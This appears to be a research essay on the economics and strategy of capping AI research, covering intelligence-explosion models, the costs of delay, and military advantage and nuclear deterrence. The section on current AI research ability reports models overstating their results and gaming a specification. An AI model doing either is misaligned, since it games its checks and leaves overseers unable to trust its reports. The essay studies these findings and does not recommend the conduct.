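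Labor also affects output much more than research does. Erdil and Barnett estimate that 1 percent more labor raises output by about 0.6 percent, around five times the effect of 1 percent more research. At those rates, doubling labor would raise American output by about 52 percent, while doubling research would raise it by about 9 percent. Even if research explained all growth in total factor productivity, doubling research would raise output by only about 23 percent.

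They also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They judged that just six of the 14 tasks an American occupational survey lists for medical scientists require only abstract reasoning. Those six include just one of the five most important tasks. The other four include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They argue that by the time AI can do whole research jobs, it will already be able to do most other jobs, which are worth more in total.

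Erdil and Barnett expect AI to improve mainly through more computing power, with research playing a smaller part. If they are right, banning automated AI research would sacrifice little, since companies could still automate ordinary work.

Critics reply that GDP understates what medical research is worth to patients. They also argue that research rewards skill more than most work does. A field advances through its few best ideas, and researchers can discard the bad ones. An AI that occasionally has excellent ideas but often makes mistakes might therefore be useful in research long before anyone would let it perform surgery. Automating research on AI, chips and weapons could also increase a country's power even if it did little for GDP.

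Medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research because AI researchers work mostly at computers. Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work, because success is often easy to measure, the commercial reward is large, and the companies have detailed records of how their staff do the job.

The most important reply is that better AI, unlike a better tractor, might help to invent its successor. The 20 percent figure comes from decades when research could not multiply the number of researchers, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if it could. Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating all research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. They dispute only that research would be the most valuable use of such a technology.

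### How AI progress could feed on itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress speeds itself up through better software alone, with a fixed stock of chips and human researchers. When AI systems find ways to do the same work with less computing power, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who find further savings. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched experts at this work at roughly today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million.

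Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists measure this effect with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total past research doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research produces more than enough extra AI researchers for the next doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

The table shows how sensitive the result is. It assumes, for illustration, that AI does all the research, that AI researchers never duplicate one another's work, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

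| r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 29 months | 12 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 2 months | 3 years |
| 1.9 | 10 days | 1.7 years |

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

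In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) asked whether this loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of AI software raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. For progress to accelerate by itself, that gain must roughly double the productivity of AI research, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

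The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues took the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026, assumed no gain at the start, and spread the increase over those 16 points. They got about 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same range. They think even fourfold is very likely too high, but they expect the gain per point to keep rising as models improve.

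Their threshold assumes that r is 1. If r were 1.9, the top of Chan and colleagues' range, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent a point, and the 9 percent would exceed it. The evidence therefore can't establish that the loop is too weak, although the inflated survey answers make it more likely that it is.

### Efficiency and capability must both improve

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits AI progress, which the standard equation treats as one quantity, into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli finds that an intelligence explosion needs both to improve quickly enough, because neither can make up for the other.

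If only efficiency improves, AI does the tasks it can already do with less and less compute, but the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips still run the same number of AI researchers, who now have more work to cover.

Tadepalli used recent trends to estimate a number for each condition, and an explosion requires both numbers to exceed 1. Efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the research workforce by a factor of about 2.4. The efficiency number is the ratio of these growth rates, measured in logarithms, which is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of total research therefore made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain an explosion.

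For capability, Tadepalli used tests by METR that measure the longest task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In the model, 46 percent of the growth comes from better software and the rest from more computing power. Another assumption is that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work still left to people. The resulting capability number is 3.45, well above the threshold.

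Both numbers are very uncertain, with plausible ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published evidence, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49 percent chance, because the inputs were chosen to span the evidence, much of it from before AI did a large share of the research. A more robust finding is that efficiency was the lower number in 80 percent of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle.

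The model leaves out researchers' need for computing power to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion. It also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, which could cause one.

### Chips and time as limits

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which uses a lot of computing power. If a company had a million automated researchers but no extra chips for experiments, most of their ideas might go untested. How much they could contribute would then depend on whether careful thought can replace experiments.

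Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek combined computing power and research labor between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two at 2.58. At any value above 1, more research labor can make up for scarce computing power, and an intelligence explosion remains possible.

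The same data support the opposite conclusion if useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Under that assumption, the cost of each experiment has risen faster than researchers' pay, and the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers without adding experiments brings no progress at all.

The data also include only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that spending on experiments was always one third of spending on training. The results don't depend on the exact fraction, but they would be affected if it changed over the decade. Experiments on small models often predict results on large ones, which favors the first estimate, but nobody knows how far this holds.

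Erdil and Barnett expect the supply of chips to limit how much automation can speed up AI research. They point to American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. If AI research were similar and thinking made up half of its cost, unlimited thinking would multiply research output only about fivefold, with no further gain until someone built more chips.

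Training time is another limit on growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if the time each feedback cycle takes shrinks toward zero. Large training runs can take three months or more. If every cycle took three months, there could be only four generations a year, however much each improved on the last. Progress could still be extremely fast. If four successive generations were 2, 3, 4 and 5 times as good as their predecessors, the total gain for the year would be 120-fold. Companies can also shorten the cycle by improving an existing model instead of training a new one.

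### When faster AI research lifts the whole economy

An explosion of progress inside AI companies might do little for anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that raise output across the economy. AI could improve quickly at the narrow skills, where a computer can check the results within minutes, but slowly at the broad ones for lack of good data. They consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. It might bring more breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

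An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose that half of a model's computing power goes to one process and half to another, and AI can improve only the first. Even if the first came to need no computing power, the total needed would fall by only half.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if the gains do spread. In the model, advances in one field make research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of other sectors led within six years to a singularity, the point at which the equations give infinite output. Weak links didn't prevent this as long as automation spread fast enough,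 an assumption that skeptics of explosive growth reject.

The simulation suggests that a research ceiling could sacrifice a great deal of value. But AI could also speed up AI progress through hardware. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough, judgment-based odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration alone: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. If these odds are roughly right, a ban limited to software research would delay an acceleration more than prevent it, because the chip loops could still drive one, but only after new factories that take years to build. A broader ban would have to cover AI that designs chips, and perhaps robots that make them, which would give up much more of AI's ordinary economic value.

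### How well AI does research now

In October 2026, Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. Two models that had not seen the human method failed, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

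Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions from unpublished research, so the agents couldn't have memorized the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. When the team repeated the test with a different model and different supporting software, the agents failed in the same ways. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) adds that the evaluators recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome. Still, two questions are a very small sample.

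AI does much better when a computer can score the work. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* tested three models on training a small image-recognition network as quickly as possible. Fable 5 excelled at both the task and specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal while defeating its purpose. AI's research judgment may be improving too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

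A research ceiling agreed today would mostly forbid fast engineering and tuning, because AI still has few original ideas in AI research. That could change quickly. Chan and colleagues extrapolate that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last months. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

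### Would the benefits be late or lost?

Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring benefits forward "by years or decades", but that the current pace of AI progress would eventually help to deliver them. On that account, a research ceiling would delay the benefits without removing them.

The length of the delay depends partly on how much the ban slows existing work. Under a complete ban, researchers would lose the AI assistance they already use, so progress would fall below today's pace, though more computing power would still bring improvements. If better software accounts for 46 percent of progress, as in Tadepalli's calculation, a ban that halved the speed of software research would leave overall progress at 77 percent of its old pace, so ten years' worth of progress would take thirteen years. Even if software stopped improving altogether, the same progress would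 take about eighteen and a half years, provided that computing power kept growing as fast as before.

A ban would cause a longer delay if automated research would otherwise lead to an intelligence explosion. In the earlier table, a thousandfold gain in efficiency takes between 1.7 and 3 years with r above 1, compared with five years at a steady pace, so a ban would delay it by two or three years. A millionfold gain would take about two to four years instead of ten. The delay for patients and consumers might be shorter, because drug trials, factories and building permits would take time either way.

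The weak point in this comparison is the steady pace, which companies have sustained partly by more than doubling their staff each year. A company with 5,000 researchers that kept growing at that rate would need nearly 5 million after eight years. If the number of human researchers instead stays fixed and r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, so a thousandfold gain that starts with a six-month doubling would take about 500 years. This example exaggerates the slowdown because it leaves out better chips and new kinds of software tools, but the length of a ban still matters. For a decade or so, human researchers could probably reach much of what automated research would have found, only later, but under a permanent ban the more distant gains might never come.

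A complete ban may also be more than its supporters need. In Tadepalli's model, reducing the efficiency number by about 6 percent brings it down to the threshold and rules out an explosion, however fast capability improves. Regulators couldn't rely on such a small cut, because the true number might be 2.5, which would require a 60 percent cut. Amodei's speed limit on self-improvement would also stop short of a ban, since AI could still do research as long as the people checking it could keep up.

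A ban could also slow safety research. Altman and Pachocki argue that researchers will need AI to make enough progress on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. If they are right, a complete ban would delay the safeguards that its supporters want in place before it ends. Governments could exempt safety research, but inspectors would have trouble telling it apart from other AI research, since both involve training models and testing them.

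## What does it cost to wait?

A temporary ceiling on AI would delay its benefits. Aguirre accepts the delay because almost everyone would still benefit in the end. He warns in Keep The Future Human that if humanity rushed and failed, there might be nobody left to benefit.

The number of people left out of "almost everyone" depends on the length of the delay. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the 8.2 billion alive. After a two-year delay, more than 98 percent of today's population would still be alive to benefit. Over thirty years, 1.8 billion people would die at that rate, more than a fifth of today's population.

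The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote *The Costs of Caution* (2023) after a critic of a proposed AI moratorium pointed out that the terminally ill can't wait for one. She argued that if AI could do everything medical researchers do, a cancer cure that people might otherwise find in 2200 could arrive within years. Her grandparents were in their nineties, and she thought faster AI might be their best chance of living much longer. She still wanted to slow AI development, because humanity could not recover from a large enough catastrophe.

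### The break-even risk

The simplest way to compare the two dangers is to count deaths. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a ten-year delay would cost 600 million lives. That is 7.3 percent of everyone alive, so it equals the expected loss from a 7.3 percent risk of killing everyone. If superintelligence would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the delay would cost 60 million lives and the break-even risk would be 0.73 percent. In general,

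$$\text{break-even risk} = \frac{f \times 60\text{ million} \times T}{8.2\text{ billion}}$$

where T is the delay in years and f is the share of deaths that only superintelligence could prevent.

| Delay | f = 100% | f = 10% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.5% | 0.15% | 0.015% |
| 10 years | 7.3% | 0.73% | 0.07% |
| 30 years | 22% | 2.2% | 0.22% |

The table should be compared with the reduction in risk from the delay, which may be much smaller than the whole risk. Suppose that ten years of safety research would cut the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 5 percent. The delay would save 410 million people on average, so it would be worthwhile if f were below about 68 percent. If the research did not reduce the risk, the delay would cause deaths without preventing any.

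Counting deaths ignores how many years of life each person loses. Suppose superintelligence cured diseases but didn't slow aging, and each person it saved lived another 15 years. A ten-year delay would then take 9 billion years of life. Extinction would take 328 billion, because people alive today have about 40 years left on average. The break-even risk would therefore fall to 2.7 percent. If superintelligence ended aging, the break-even risk would return to about 7 percent, because each death would take centuries of life, whether it came from the delay or from extinction.

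Waiting also harms people who survive the delay, because they miss out on a better quality of life in the meantime. If superintelligence made each year twice as good without making lives longer, a ten-year delay would take away an eighth of the remaining well-being of a person with 40 years left. Avoiding that loss would justify a risk of up to 12.5 percent, or less if AI short of superintelligence could provide some of the improvement.

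Counting future people favors waiting. Extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, while a ten-year delay would cost them very little. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and anyone who accepts it would wait a long time for even a small reduction in risk. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes it and objects to giving risks to human existence such extraordinary moral weight. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could easily be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

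### Why longer lives matter more than higher incomes

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who helped develop the weak-link model, asks how long people should run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. He made up both numbers for illustration.

Whether to wait depends on how much people value staying alive compared with consuming more. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. That is about six times average consumption of $40,000. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of death, an expected loss worth about 6 percent of consumption. The gain is larger, so people should run it. As they grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra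 consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times consumption.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. If γ is 2, well-being in Jones's units is

$$u(c) = 7 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where c is consumption relative to today's. Well-being is now 6, and even infinite consumption could never raise it above 7.

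| γ | Years of use | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the risk were 2 percent a year instead of 1, people should never turn the AI on, whichever value of γ is right. Jones finds the results for γ = 1 unappealing because they imply that infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

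Jones then considers an AI that carries a single risk at the start and might also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
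| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2, infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, but longer lives raise it to 29 percent. This is because even infinite consumption can't make a year more than one sixth better than it is today, while a longer life adds whole years. Jones points out that reduced mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change a person's chance of being alive.

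These cutoffs apply to a choice between using the AI now and never using it. Jones notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced, which is the argument for a temporary ceiling.

His value of life can also be used to estimate roughly how much a ceiling would have to reduce extinction risk to justify the lost income. At $10 million a life, removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth $100,000 to each American. In the weak-link model with σ at 0.3, infinite cognitive work raises output by 19 percent, or about $7,600 a year per person if consumption rises as much. Giving that up for ten years would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Jones's follow-up paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), compares AI with Covid, when the United States effectively gave up about 4 percent of GDP to address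 a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

### Bostrom's case for moving fast

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks what timing would be best for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease, where the patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without the operation, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

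His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they would have about 1,400. Building it would therefore raise life expectancy if the chance x of killing everyone satisfied

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

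A temporary ceiling is better represented by his next model, in which safety research reduces the risk while people wait. If the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r, the best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

where m₀ is the share of people who die each year without superintelligence and m₁ is the share who die with it. Roughly, another year of waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the share of people who would die during that year. Very fast and very slow safety research therefore both lead to short waits, because fast research soon finishes the job and slow research isn't worth waiting for.

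The table shows how long it is best to wait if the risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Each row adds an assumption to those in the row above.

| Assumptions | Initial risk of 20% | Initial risk of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Only length of life counts | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after superintelligence is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
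| Each added year is worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The short waits depend on a simplification that makes delay look deadlier than it is. Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year because that gives people an average of 40 years to live. But it also implies about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the yearly total from his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Real death rates are low now and will rise as today's population ages. With the current rate of about 0.75 percent, the formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. Allowing for aging shortens the wait to about ten years.

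The best timing also differs between people. An 80-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 5 percent chance of dying within a year and might reasonably want superintelligence soon. A healthy 20-year-old's chance is about 0.07 percent, so they would lose almost nothing by waiting. Bostrom argues that a society that prioritizes its worst-off members should move faster, since the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain.

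Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a finished system. In his fuller model, the risk falls 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI exists, then 25 percent a year for another year, and more slowly after that. The best plan in this model is usually to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A tool ceiling would stop development too early for this plan. OpenAI's rising ceiling fits it better, because developers could proceed when their safeguards proved good enough.

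He warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. If it exempted national security, development might shift to the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI might advance abruptly when the pause ended. A pause could also become permanent without anyone intending it. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very sick, so at every deadline they would have reason to wait a little longer.

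### Replies to Bostrom

Many objections concern what people want besides a long life. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit said that people also want their children to live happily and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, added that by the paper's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he wouldn't endorse on its own.

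Kulveit also predicted that people would quote Bostrom's paper as a general argument for speed. Within days, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) introduced it in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under a heading that said superintelligence could save lives, "so we should go for it". Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

Another commenter tested how much the result depends on ignoring future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, launching in eight months is best for people alive now and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for the sake of everyone born later, they would wait eleven years, which would cut the risk from about 19 percent to 6 percent. This seriously weakens Bostrom's case for short waits, since many parents would sacrifice much more for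 their children.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Nobody could opt out of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. Haggstrom thinks unanimous consent would be too much to ask, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Others doubted that everyone would get the longer lives. One commenter calculated that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would hardly change. Since many people still die because they can't get cheap, decades-old drugs, the assumption of equal access needs a better defense than Bostrom gives it.

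### If only a small share of the benefit needs superintelligence

The arguments make different assumptions about what superintelligence adds. Aguirre believes that AI tools can provide almost all of the benefits, so delaying superintelligence would lose little. Piper's case for faster cures starts with AI that can do the work of human researchers. Limiting AI to human level would still allow this, although she expects much better systems to follow soon. Jones doesn't say how capable his AI is, and human-level machines might be enough for 10 percent growth. Bostrom deliberately doesn't distinguish AGI from superintelligence, and in his main models all of the added life comes from launching superintelligence.

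The table shows what happens if AI below the ceiling could deliver nine tenths of the added life. The results for Jones's model use γ = 2 and assume 10 percent growth with or without superintelligence.

| Highest acceptable risk | All of the added life needs superintelligence | A tenth of it does |
|---|---|---|
| Counting deaths, ten-year delay | 7.3% | 0.73% |
| Jones, now or never | 25% | 1.8% |
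| Bostrom, now or never | 97% | 9.7% |

The best time to launch changes even more. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, with a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 53 years. His fuller model gives a smaller change because it discounts the future and assumes most safety progress comes early. In that model, if AGI were available now with a 50 percent risk, the best pause would be about 1.3 years, or 6.3 years if medicine had already cut death rates as far as superintelligence could.

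Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify a longer wait. He writes that it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch if people were confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years without AGI. He doesn't estimate how likely such progress is, an omission one commenter complained about. He expects AI just short of AGI to cut death rates slowly because new treatments need long trials and then time to spread. Treatments designed by a superintelligence would face many of the same delays, yet in his models death rates fall as soon as it launches.

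In his reply to another commenter, Bostrom said that AI short of full superintelligence might speed up research on aging. He saw this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible, when medical researchers would have the most capable AI.

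## What military advantage would rivals give up?

Everyone would share the loss of lives and income from a delay. Governments also care about their position relative to one another, and that concern may be the biggest factor in whether the United States and China accept a ceiling. If superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest, neither government would easily give up the chance to have it first or trust a rival's promise not to build it.

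Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025). In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, uses a narrower military test. A state must be able to disable every other country's nuclear arsenal at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

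### How a lead could become dominance

In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best people, to get through decades of military research in a few years. In the Gulf War, the coalition fought an Iraqi army of about its own size with technology that he puts 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

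A head start of a few years could become a lead of decades if research speeds up enough. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade. At that pace, a two-year head start would put a country 18 years ahead of a rival still progressing at the normal rate, and a three-year head start would put it 27 years ahead. But the forecast requires only AI that can replace human researchers in large numbers, which a human-level ceiling would allow. And the coalition had spent those decades building its weapons and training with them, as well as inventing them.

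Other writers emphasize particular weapons. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI could give one state a monopoly on power. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the "superweapons" they have in mind include advanced drone swarms, decisive cyberweapons and new ways of disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage any project that comes close to such a monopoly, first by hacking it and eventually perhaps by bombing its data centers. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction".

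Faster command is another advantage. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast while people think at their usual speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. A government whose AI could sort reports and draft options would cope better at that speed than one without such AI, but it would also have less time to notice the AI's mistakes.

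### What present AI does for armies and hackers

Armies are already trying to use AI to speed up command. For *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the think tank RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from journals linked to the Chinese military. The articles concentrate on the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Their writers want AI to combine information from different services, coordinate groups of unmanned weapons and speed up decisions. They also want it to manage supplies, transport and repairs.

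The same writers complain about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who don't understand AI. They pay little attention to escalation or to losing control of the systems. Wang and colleagues caution that academic journals may not reflect what Chinese units do. Still, these plans call for competent software that people direct. Tegmark counts today's military AI as tool AI because commanders want to stay in control of it.

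Cheap autonomy may matter more in battle than brilliance. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* introduces a RAND report on four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and hacking against cyberdefense. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes its main example, in which 950 simple drones beat a more sophisticated force. The underlying model dates from the First World War. In its usual form,

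$$\text{fighting strength} = \text{quality} \times \text{number}^2$$

Each extra drone adds to its own side's fire and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets, so a force with a third as many drones would need each one to be nine times as effective to match its opponent. If future battles work roughly this way, the side that can build the most drones that fly themselves adequately will win. A drone that can only fly and fight is narrow, so it would be legal even under the tool ceiling.

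The clearest jump in 2026 came in hacking. In April, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and offered it to selected organizations to help them secure their software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It concluded that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A seven-month lead matters to an attacker but is short by the standards of military planning. Mythos was also well short of superintelligence, so a cap on AI at human level would have left its hacking ability legal for everyone.

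### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that any lead would be decisive. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities, which would make the attack suicidal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways to overcome this capability. An attacker could destroy the whole arsenal at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

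Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do all of this, with better sensors finding the quietest submarines, tiny drones sabotaging launchers, and robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think this would be far harder than it sounds. Submarines are difficult to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another underwater. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but navies could respond with jamming and decoys.

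The attacker also has to find every submarine, since a single one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it has a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. At 99 percent each, it still has a one in ten chance of missing at least one. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all ten, it would need about 99.9 percent for each. It would also have to destroy the rival's other weapons at the same moment.

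China and Russia carry some of their missiles on trucks, and AI is well suited to spotting trucks in satellite images. But a country can hide the trucks under netting, build dummies or drive faster, none of which requires advanced technology. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed.

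Missile defense has similar problems. Interceptors have less than 30 minutes to hit targets moving at 20 times the speed of sound, possibly among many decoys. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect shield would not stop a bomb delivered by underwater drone or smuggled in beforehand.

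In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon suggests asking what even a superintelligence couldn't do. It couldn't break the laws of physics or know, before the order went out, which plan a general had picked by flipping a coin in private. It also couldn't rehearse a disarming strike on a real enemy, so no leader could be sure its forecast of success was right. Fearon concedes that an AI able to brainwash generals would defeat these defenses, but thinks nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser worries.

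Cyberattack is the hardest route to judge. Winter-Levy regards it as the most plausible way for AI to disrupt nuclear command, but he gives three obstacles: launch networks are probably among the best protected in any country, an intruder who stays inside one risks discovery and retaliation, and nobody can test an attack on the real system without seeming to start a war.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that deterrence has survived mainly because defeating it costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. But if AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, defending would be cheaper than attacking. Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of developing and producing military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country ahead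 in AI could then afford radar satellites to search for submarine wakes, fleets of underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

Pimpale's figures make this look difficult. At two American rocket companies, research takes 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI made both free, the other 31 to 51 percent would remain, so costs would fall two- or threefold. Pimpale answers that AI would also lower the price of parts. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. Even a tenfold saving would only bring the $10 million interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the rival could add decoys for much less.

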